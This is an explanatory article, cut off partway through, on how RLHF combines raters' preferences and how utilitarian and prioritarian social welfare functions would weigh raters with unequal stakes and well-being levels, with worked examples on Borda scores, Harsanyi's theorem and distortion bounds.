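# Utilitarian and prioritarian pooling of human feedback in AI training when raters have unequal stakes

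## How human ratings train a model, and what a social welfare function adds

Utilitarian and prioritarian pooling are two ways of combining many people's judgements to train an AI model. The people who rate a model's answers disagree, and they stand to gain or lose different amounts from how the model behaves. Utilitarian pooling adds up everyone's gains and losses in well-being, weighting them equally, while prioritarian pooling gives a person's gains and losses more weight the worse off that person is.

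Utilitarianism has influenced scholarship and government for centuries, as *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) recounts. Prioritarianism is much younger, and philosophers took it up widely only after a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit. Economists had been working with the same formula since the 1970s. Both views bear on AI training because the usual way of training a model on human judgements has to combine those judgements somehow.

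### From ratings to a trained model

A language model trained only to continue internet text may produce repetitive or harmful output. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the leading companies' primary strategy for making models capable, controllable and aligned with human values.

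The method begins with raters, also called annotators or labellers, who read a prompt and two responses and mark the response that better meets some criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased. Developers have found raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, or have built their own platforms. Some projects instead ask raters to rank several responses, and developers often split these rankings into pairs. The resulting preference data are a list of records, each containing a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the one they rejected. The records don't include how well off the rater is or how much the choice mattered to them.

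The Bradley–Terry model connects these records to numbers. It assumes that every response y to a given prompt has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

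Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so as to minimise a loss that sums, over all records,

log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

A record adds little to the loss when the network scores the preferred response well above the other, and a lot when it scores the other response higher. The purpose of the fitted reward model is to score responses that no rater has read. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the model must generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the raters in the sample to a much broader population of users.

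The last step trains the language model itself, which researchers at this stage call a policy: a rule π that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

(average reward of π's responses) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The penalty stops the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)), its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is large, a small increase in a response's reward makes the model give it much more often. Halpern and colleagues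 conclude that an error in combining judgements can look minor in the reward model and still have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

Variants of the method do not solve the problem of disagreement between raters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparison records without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI uses a language model to make many of the comparisons based on a written list of principles, but someone still has to decide whose views go into the list.

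### One reward model is already a rule for settling disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score for all raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, states the underlying assumption that all raters share the same latent preference mechanism. Any disagreement is then noise around a common truth. This is a fair approximation for questions such as whether a piece of code runs, but it fails when raters want different things. A common refinement gives each rater a number for how closely their choices follow the scores, but it still assumes one set of scores for everyone.

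Suppose ten people have conflicting interests in two responses, A and B. Eight are at well-being level 80 and gain 2 each if the model gives A rather than B. The other two are at level 20 and lose 6 each. Each person rates the pair once and correctly picks the response that is better for them, so the data contain eight preferences for A and two for B. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.80. If the original model gave the two responses equally often, the trained model gives A 80 per cent of the time with β = 1 and more than 98 per cent of the time with β = 3.

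That calculation did not use the 2, the 6, the 80 or the 20. If the two people at level 20 stood to lose 10 each, or 19, the records, the scores and the final policy would be the same.

The developers have therefore adopted a way of settling the conflict, whether or not they meant to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that every training objective of this sort implicitly defines a collective decision rule over what the model might do. Conitzer and colleagues describe pooled training on diverse data as a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that with more than two responses, the developers' rule is a known voting method, the Borda count. Some developers also replace the raters' answers with the majority answer before fitting a model. In the ten-person case, that step would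 delete the two dissenting answers.

The choice of raters also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that if the raters are contractors who do not represent the public, the policy optimises an implicit rule over the contractors' answers rather than society's preferences. But a representative sample would not help the two people at level 20, because they already make up their proper fifth of the sample.

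*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the term "anonymous RLHF" for training that ignores who gave which answer, and calculates how a rater's answers on one query change a weighted total of everyone's welfare. The effect is the product of how far the rater's preference on that query departs from the pooled model's prediction and how sensitive people's welfare is to what the model learns from the query, given how people will use the model. Fitting the pooled data takes account of the departure but not the sensitivity. Including the sensitivity requires specifying how welfare adds up across people.

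### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function takes a list of well-being numbers, one for each person, and returns a single number by which to rank the options. The legal scholar Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, sets out the framework for choices by governments. It can also be applied to AI training, where the options are responses or policies and the people are whoever the model's behaviour affects. The numbers w₁, w₂, …, wₙ denote the well-being of n people under one option.

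The framework does not specify what well-being is. It could be the quality of a person's experiences, the satisfaction of their preferences, or the possession of goods that count regardless of what the person feels or wants. The framework does require interpersonal comparability, meaning that one person's numbers can be compared with another's on a common scale. Adler distinguishes comparisons of levels (whether one person is better off than another) from comparisons of differences (whether one person's gain is larger than another's).

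The utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The average gives the same ranking as long as the number of people stays fixed.

A prioritarian rule first passes each number through a function g and then adds:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g must be strictly increasing, so that more well-being is always better, and strictly concave, so that each extra unit of well-being adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple choice. It rises by 0.110 when well-being goes from 20 to 21 and by 0.056 when it goes from 80 to 81, so the same unit counts about twice as much for the person at 20. Here g discounts well-being itself, which is different from the familiar idea that an extra pound does more for the poor than for the rich. Utilitarians accept that idea too, and the well-being numbers already reflect it.

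The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes utilitarianism as a single ranking and prioritarianism as a family of rankings, one for each choice of g. Two subfamilies are used most in practice.

The isoelastic or Atkinson family has one parameter, γ (gamma), for aversion to inequality:

W = (1/(1 − γ)) · (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ))

Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, go through the formula's special cases. At γ = 0 it is the utilitarian sum. At γ = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the sum of the logarithms of the wᵢ replaces it. The weight on a small gain to someone at level w is w^(−γ). A small gain at level 20 therefore counts 4^γ times as much as the same gain at level 80: twice as much at γ = 0.5 (the square-root case, up to a constant factor), four times at γ = 1, and sixteen times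 at γ = 2. Multiplying everyone's well-being by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, but moving the zero point can. When γ is above 0, the weight on a small gain also grows without limit as a person's level approaches zero.

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses this family to study when a generative AI tool should ask its user a question before responding. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the closely related power mean, whose parameter p corresponds to 1 − γ, to compare voting rules by the welfare they produce.

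The Nash product, or Nash welfare, multiplies where the utilitarian rule adds:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ

It is the Atkinson rule at γ = 1 in another form, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) relies on that equivalence in dividing goods among people. Halpern and colleagues give an example. One response is worth 2 to everybody. Another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but for each pair of people the product is 4 under the even response and 3 under the uneven one. (A training method known as Nash learning from human feedback is something else. It looks for an equilibrium in a game between policies and does not multiply anyone's well-being.)

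The Kolm–Pollak family uses an exponential curve, with a parameter k greater than zero:

W = −(e^(−k·w₁) + e^(−k·w₂) + … + e^(−k·wₙ))

Here the relative weight on small gains to two people depends on the absolute difference between their levels. A unit at level 20 counts e^(60k) times as much as a unit at level 80, and the same ratio holds between levels 120 and 180. Adding the same amount to everyone's level does not change the ranking, but multiplying everyone's level by the same factor can. The formula also works for levels of zero or below, where many of the Atkinson formulas fail. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) applies these functions to incomes and criticises them for not guaranteeing a positive income to someone who starts with a low one.

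The maximin rule looks only at the person at the bottom:

W = the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

Prioritarian rules approach maximin as γ or k grows. Economists often prefer leximin, a refinement that breaks a tie between the worst off by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle separates the utilitarian rule from the prioritarian ones. It holds that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person improves the outcome, provided that nothing is lost, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. In the encyclopedia's example, four people are at levels 10, 2, 25 and 5, and moving 3 units from the first to the second gives 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total stays at 42, so the utilitarian rule is indifferent. The sum of square roots rises, because the second person's gain adds 0.82 and the first person's loss subtracts only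 0.52. The sum also rises with any other strictly concave g.

Some economists use a weaker version, in which such a transfer must not make things worse (Sakamoto 2021, *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*). The utilitarian sum passes this test. So does maximin, which fails the strict version because a transfer between two people who both stay above the minimum doesn't change its score. Sakamoto also notes that either version makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's. Otherwise, "the same amount" lost and gained has no meaning.

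### Level, stake and vote

A person's level is how well off they are, and their stake is how much their well-being differs between the options on offer. Their vote is the single choice they record in a comparison. People often confuse these. For example, a demand that training give more weight to "those most affected" could refer to people who are badly off or to people with a lot to lose. These may be different people, since someone at level 90 may have a great deal at stake in how a model answers while someone at level 10 has nothing.

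Majority voting counts votes and responds to neither levels nor stakes. The utilitarian rule responds to stakes only. To compare A with B it takes the difference between two sums, and that difference is just the sum of everyone's stakes:

(w₁(A) − w₁(B)) + (w₂(A) − w₂(B)) + … + (wₙ(A) − wₙ(B))

Under a utilitarian rule, adding 50 to one person's well-being under both responses doesn't affect the comparison, because the 50 cancels. Under a prioritarian rule, each person's term is g(wᵢ(A)) − g(wᵢ(B)), and the 50 doesn't cancel because g is curved. The size of the term therefore depends on both the person's stake and how well off they are.

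The ten-person case illustrates the difference with numbers. If eight people are at 80 and two are at 20 under B, then A puts the eight at 82 and the two at 14. The table compares the gains of the eight with the losses of the two, first in the basic case and then with one feature of the two people changed at a time.

| Situation of the two people | Majority vote | Sum of well-being | Sum of square roots |
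|---|---|---|---|
| At level 20, lose 6 each | A (8 to 2) | A (+16 against −12) | B (+0.89 against −1.46) |
| At level 20, lose 10 each | A (8 to 2) | B (+16 against −20) | B (+0.89 against −2.62) |
| At level 80, lose 6 each | A (8 to 2) | A (+16 against −12) | A (+0.89 against −0.68) |

Raising the stake from 6 to 10 reverses the utilitarian verdict without changing the vote. If the level rises from 20 to 80, the square-root verdict reverses, but neither the vote nor the sum changes. A vote count requires only the raters' marks, the sum requires stakes in a common unit, and the sum of square roots requires levels as well.

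In the basic case, the other rules that give priority to the badly off also rank B above A, as the square root does. The geometric mean of the ten levels, which ranks options just as the Nash product does, is 57.6 under A and 60.6 under B. The lowest level, which maximin uses, is 14 under A and 20 under B. The Atkinson family ranks B higher once γ exceeds roughly 0.18, and the Kolm–Pollak family does so once k exceeds roughly 0.0045. Those are mild degrees of priority, but total well-being is close, at 684 under A and 680 under B, so a small extra weight on the two people is enough to put B ahead.

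Unlike maximin, the square-root rule lets large enough gains to the better off outweigh losses to the worse off. If the two people at level 20 lost only 2 each, their combined loss in square roots would be 0.46, less than the others' unchanged gain of 0.89, so the rule would select A. Maximin would still select B, even if the eight others stood to gain 200 each.

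## The case for adding up gains and losses equally

A utilitarian would choose A in that last case, because eight gains of 200 outweigh two losses of 2. For a long time, though, utilitarians said little about why well-being should be added up. Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affected, and Mill called the general happiness a good to the aggregate of all persons. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that neither justified choosing a plain sum over, say, the sum of a concave function of well-being.

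The economist Harsanyi (1955) supplied the missing argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider it a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory in the last century.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A trained policy is itself a lottery over responses, so the argument carries over to AI training quite directly. Its premises are:

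- Each person's ranking of lotteries, by how good they are for that person, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, by how good they are all things considered, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the ex ante Pareto principle. "Ex ante" means that it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.)

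Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average. A person's numbers come from comparing outcomes with gambles. If Ann's worst outcome has utility 0 and her best has utility 1, then an outcome exactly as good for her as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst has utility 0.7. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

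Harsanyi proved that, given these premises, the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with two people. Let V(a, s) be the overall value of an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility s, with V(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob s, and tails gives both 0. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob s.

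Ann has the same chances in both tosses, and so does Bob. By the Pareto principle, the tosses are equally good overall. The overall value of a toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so

½·V(a, s) + ½·V(0, 0) = ½·V(a, 0) + ½·V(0, s)

and therefore V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s). When Bob stays at 0 whatever happens, only Ann's good is in question and the overall ranking has to follow hers. This makes V(a, 0) equal to a times some positive constant w. The same reasoning for Bob gives V(0, s) = v·s, and the result is

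V(a, s) = w·a + v·s

The argument extends to any number of people. Its critics mostly attack the premises. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the first toss, in which Ann and Bob do well or badly together. Prioritarian rules conflict with the premises over gambles that affect only one person. Greaves also mentions an objection to deferring to people's prospects at all. On this view, people may have the final say over their tastes, but their factual beliefs also shape how they judge a gamble, and those beliefs do not deserve the same deference.

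### The weights and the meaning of the numbers

The theorem does not determine w and v, so an overall ranking that counts Ann's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's satisfies every premise. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 1991) therefore describes Harsanyi's rules as "weighted utilitarian".

In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and ranks lotteries from that position. The equal chances produce equal weights, but the argument assumes interpersonal comparability, because the observer must compare being Ann with being Bob. It also depends on the observer's attitude to risk. John Rawls later used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, and concluded that people behind it would choose by maximin.

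Amartya Sen and Weymark raise a deeper objection. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and a certain 25 is as good for Ann as an even chance of 0 or 100. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility then behaves like the square root of her well-being, since √25 is halfway between √0 and √100. If everyone is like Ann, the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is a sum of square roots of well-being, which is a prioritarian formula. The theorem supports utilitarianism only if the utilities measure well-being itself, and the premises don't guarantee that they do.

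Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being had a definite scale before decision theory. People could rank lives as better or worse, but the meaning of "well-being" did not determine when one improvement was twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to determine this and then showed that utilitarianism is true on the resulting scale. If Greaves is right, the dispute with Sen and Weymark is about what "well-being" means. Weymark (2005) conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he didn't think the philosophers who pointed it out had settled the matter.

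Even if Greaves is right, the theorem makes a strong case only for some weighted sum of utilities, measured by people's preferences between gambles. Weighting everyone equally needs a further argument, and so does measuring utility in any other way.

### Average reward as the goal of training

Several recent papers on AI training treat users' average utility as what a good method should maximise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, justify this by citing Harsanyi's theorem, and note that economists have mostly used additive welfare functions since then. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, present it more modestly, as a minimal requirement for any method meant to serve people who disagree.

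These papers go beyond the theorem by counting every user once, which fixes the weights, and by inferring the size of a person's utility differences from how consistently that person chooses between responses. Harsanyi's utilities come from gambles instead. A person could choose very consistently on a trivial matter of style. Sen and Weymark's objection therefore applies more strongly to these papers than to Harsanyi.

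Average utility is an attractive goal when people's stakes are unequal, because a sum already gives more influence to those with more to gain or lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 students in every 100 lose 1 unit of utility each from the extra text, and that the other 20 gain 10 units each because they learn how to pay for college. The total is +120, so a utilitarian keeps the information in without needing to give the 20 students' gains extra weight.

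The sum responds just as much to preferences that are extreme for bad reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* also warns that catering to the most extreme preferences in a population could be dangerous. A utilitarian can answer that a strong preference is not the same as a large effect on well-being, but a developer who has only ratings may struggle to tell them apart.

### What a reward model actually maximises

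Ordinary RLHF does not compute this sum. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the earlier theorem linking reward models to the Borda count. They consider a single prompt and assume that the developers have unlimited comparisons, that both responses in each comparison come from the same pool of candidates, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give every response its own score. P(y ≻ z) denotes the share of raters who prefer y to z.

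At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, a tiny change in the score r(y) neither raises nor lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

where z runs over the pool. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the chance that y wins against a random candidate. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, because σ is an increasing function. So one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has the higher Borda score.

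The Borda score can rank responses differently from total well-being even when every majority prefers the response with higher total well-being. Suppose ten people compare three responses and always pick the one that is better for them.

| Response | Level of each of six people | Level of each of four people | Total well-being | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 740 | 60% |
| B | 60 | 60 | 600 | 70% |
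| C | 50 | 55 | 520 | 20% |

A has the highest total, and six of the ten people prefer it to each of the others. But B wins more comparisons than A because all ten people prefer B to C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.31 above A. If the original model gave the three responses equally often, a model trained with β = 3 gives B about 71 per cent of the time and A about 28 per cent. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have scored higher than B.

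This happens because the Borda score uses only each person's ranking of the candidates. The six people prefer A to B by 30 units and the four prefer C to A by 5, but each preference counts as a single win. *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that, in ordinary cases, the reward model does rank responses by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case violates that condition because opinion is far more divided about some responses than about others.

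In real reward models, the scores of different responses depend on shared parameters, so they can't be set independently, although the proof assumes they can. Halpern and colleagues report that, under this constraint, a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features can rank a response above one that every rater prefers.

### Inconsistent raters reveal something about stakes

People don't always pick the response that is better for them. If each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, they choose more reliably the more they have at stake, and nearly at random when they have almost nothing at stake. The share of votes for a response therefore carries some information about how strong people's preferences are.

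Votes carry less and less information about the strength of preferences as those preferences get stronger. Aouad and colleagues give a case in which, on the Bradley–Terry scale, 70 per cent of people gain 1 from a response and 30 per cent lose a larger amount, M. With M = 5, the average effect is −0.8, but the response still wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons. With M = 10, the average effect is −2.3 and the response wins 51.2 per cent. The share never falls below 51 per cent, however large M becomes, because at M = 5 the losers already vote against the response nearly every time. A reward model fitted to these votes therefore scores the response above the alternative even if the harm to the minority is enormous.

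The same paper shows more generally that RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's preferences when the reward model is linear in features of the responses and the differences between those features follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who choose more predictably get less weight. A utilitarian would weight everyone equally, so that strong preferences count in full.

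### How much welfare any method must lose

Distortion measures how far a training method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. Gölz and colleagues give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. They divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces, and take the largest ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. The best possible distortion is 1, and a method with a distortion of 4 achieves, in the worst case, a quarter of the average utility people could have had.

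The results depend on how reliably people choose. In this model a person prefers y to z with probability σ(η·(u(y) − u(z))), where η is the inverse temperature. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is not the β that controls how far training moves the policy.) When η is 5, a person with the largest possible stake picks the better response more than 99 per cent of the time, and a person with a stake of 0.1 does so 62 per cent of the time.

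If each rater supplies one comparison, no method whatever can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 once η is large. The proof constructs a population in which the data are useless. With η = 5, let about 2.5 per cent of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has utility 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. Every comparison then comes out even, at 50 per cent each way. The special response provides an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but a method that sees only even splits cannot tell which response is special. With many responses to choose from, it will almost always miss.

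The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where a small stake moves the vote share by η/4 per unit of utility. The lower bound is the ratio of that slope to the curve's average slope between 0 and 1. When η is close to zero, meaning raters are very noisy, the curve is almost straight over that range, so votes are proportional to stakes and the bound approaches 1. Very noisy raters are therefore ideal for a utilitarian with unlimited data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that perfectly reliable raters reveal the order of their preferences but nothing about their intensity.

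For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues first consider training with no limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. The policy then always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most the square of the lower bound above. For large η, its distortion is at least roughly η, about twice what the best method could achieve. The table gives the bounds for a few values.

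| η | How often a person with a stake of 1 picks the better response | Distortion no method can beat | Most that RLHF can suffer without a limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback, which works from pairwise majorities without fitting a reward, achieves the lowest possible distortion exactly.

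### Whether RLHF is a decent utilitarian method

Real training limits how far the policy moves, and Gölz and colleagues found that under such a limit the distortion of RLHF can be much worse, growing exponentially with η. It can even be unlimited if developers choose the two responses in a comparison together, so that some pairs appear far more often than others.

The exponential case involves three responses, a, b and c. Nearly everyone has utility 1 for c, 1/η for a and 0 for b. A tiny minority has utility 1 for b and 0 for the others. Because c appears in the comparisons far more often than a or b, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Both usually lose, but b wins slightly more often because the minority strongly prefers it to c. With η = 10, a minority of 3 people in 10,000 is enough if c appears about 22,000 times as often as each of the others. The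 reward model then scores b above a, even though a's average utility is more than 300 times as high.

None of this would matter if the trained model could give c. In the example, the original model almost never gives c, and the limit on how far training can move the model prevents that from changing. Training can only select a or b, and it selects b.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch is at fault, not RLHF itself. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They define B as an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the distribution that generates the responses in the preference data and the original model's distribution. They also clip the rewards so that extreme scores don't dominate. In a representative range of settings, the distortion of RLHF is then proportional to η·B, up to logarithmic factors. If the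 two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times η, which is the best possible apart from the constant.

The two papers are therefore consistent. Both assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model and measure success by average utility. Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch, however extreme, and left open what happens without one, which Oko and colleagues then addressed.

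The numbers in the three-response example support their diagnosis. The example limits training to a KL divergence of log 2 from the original model. If the original model gave c once in a million answers, training could still raise c to about 7 per cent within that limit, which would earn far more reward than shifting from a to b. The disaster happens only if c is vastly rarer than that. A developer can avoid most of the danger by collecting comparisons between the model's own responses. Reusing comparisons between other models' responses is riskier.

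According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF in the matched case can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. That is a fair description when η is small, but when η is 10, no method that uses one comparison per rater, including RLHF, can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average.

These are worst cases, and measured losses can be far smaller. Brodkey and colleagues took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treated the ratings as utilities, and simulated one comparison per person. They trained with Nash learning, not RLHF, and calculated the distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as people who work from home. With η = 4, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.27, compared with a theoretical worst case of about 2.07 for the whole population. With perfectly reliable choices, for which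 the theory provides no guarantee, the average was 1.28. But most people have little at stake in a cup of coffee, so the experiment is weak evidence about cases like the Pell Grant.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix that requires no new data. They assume that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, so for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Under that assumption, the response with the higher average utility also wins the majority of comparisons. If two responses have the same average utility, the vote splits evenly, and raising one response's average pushes its share above half.

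The method uses only the direction of each majority. Ordinary RLHF fits scores to predict the exact share of votes, whereas the sign estimator fits them to put the preferred response ahead in as many comparisons as possible. In the example with ten people and three responses, this gives the correct order, A, B, C. Finding the best scores exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that they gradually sharpen during training.

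For reward models that are linear in features of the responses, the estimated direction of average preferences provably approaches the true one as the number of comparisons, n, grows. The error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data. This is slow, but the rates of earlier methods of comparable generality got worse as the number of features grew.

They tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of real survey respondents who had each answered about 500 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from a dataset of helpfulness comparisons. This gave the researchers every twin's preferences, so they could calculate the true average. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 63 degrees for ordinary RLHF and 41 degrees for the sign estimator.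 The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts raters into clusters and fits a reward model to each. These gains are encouraging because the twins' preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

The sign estimator can fail when stakes are unequal. In one version of the earlier ten-person case, eight people gain 2 each from response A and two people lose 10 each. The average effect is −0.4, so the utilitarian sum favours B, but the sign estimator follows the majority and picks A. The effects are far from symmetric, since the eight are 2.4 above the average and the two are 9.6 below it. The estimator makes the same mistake in the 70/30 case that Aouad and colleagues themselves use to criticise RLHF. It recovers the utilitarian ranking when disagreement is balanced, but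 its assumption rules out cases where a small group has an unusually large amount to lose.

### Many small gains against one grave loss

A training method that computed the sum perfectly would still face a moral objection. Suppose a response saves each of a million users a little trouble, worth 0.001 units, but makes one person 80 units worse off, the difference between a good life and a wretched one. The gains total 1,000 units, which exceeds the loss, so the method would choose the response. This seems plainly wrong to many people, because none of the million has a complaint nearly as serious as that one person's, and nobody experiences the total of 1,000.

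Utilitarians can reply by judging the choice before anyone knows who will suffer the loss. At that point, each user faces about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 80, an expected loss of 0.00008, in return for a gain of 0.001, which is more than twelve times as large. People accept this kind of trade whenever they drive to a shop to save a few minutes. A rule that forbids the response makes every user's prospects worse, which violates Harsanyi's Pareto principle.

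This reply is less persuasive when the victim is known beforehand. Low-income students who never hear about the Pell Grant did not enter a gamble on equal terms with everyone else. A utilitarian then has to defend the trade-off itself, usually step by step. Ten people losing 79 units each seems worse than one person losing 80, and a hundred people losing 78 each seems worse again. If the losses keep shrinking slightly while the number of victims grows tenfold, the series eventually reaches a vast number of people who each lose almost nothing. If every step makes things worse, that last outcome is worse than the single loss of 80. Anyone who denies this has to identify a step at which a slightly smaller loss for each of ten times as many people is not worse, or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

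## The case for extra weight on the worse off

Prioritarians also add up gains and losses across people, so they face the same series of trade-offs. Suppose the million users who gain 0.001 each are at level 80, and the one victim falls from 90 to 10. The Atkinson rule still selects the response at γ = 2 and rejects it only with a stronger priority, such as γ = 3. Prioritarians differ from utilitarians in denying that a unit of well-being matters equally whether it goes to someone thriving or someone wretched.

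### The priority view

Parfit's 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995), discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 and 9. The totals are 30 and 34, so a utilitarian would choose the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, even though that child has less to gain.

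Parfit called the idea behind this judgement the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The view concerns how well off people are in absolute terms. Parfit compared it to breathing at high altitude, which is hard for people on a mountain even if nobody lives lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone at level 10 has extra importance even if nobody is at level 20.

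The philosopher Paul Weirich defended extra weight for the worse off in *Utility Tempered with Equality* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, his argument balanced total well-being against inequality. Richard Arneson, a later defender of priority, defines the weight more exactly, holding that the value of a benefit rises with its size and falls with the recipient's well-being over their whole life, leaving out the benefit itself. On this view, a user in acute distress whose life is otherwise going very well has an urgent need but no special priority. Parfit treats concern for urgent needs as a different view, because it can favour people who are better off overall.

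### Why five conditions lead to a concave sum

Matthew Adler's work on social welfare functions turns the priority view into conditions on how to rank outcomes:

- Pareto: if nobody's level differs between two outcomes, they are equally good. If someone is better off in one and nobody is worse off, that one is better.
- Anonymity: swapping which person has which level makes no difference.
- Separability: people who are equally well off in both outcomes do not affect which is better.
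- Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in people's levels.
- Pigou–Dalton, in its strict form: a lossless transfer of well-being that narrows the gap between two people is an improvement.

Any complete and consistent ranking that satisfies all five orders outcomes by the sum of some strictly concave, increasing function of each person's well-being. An example with just three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, shows why.

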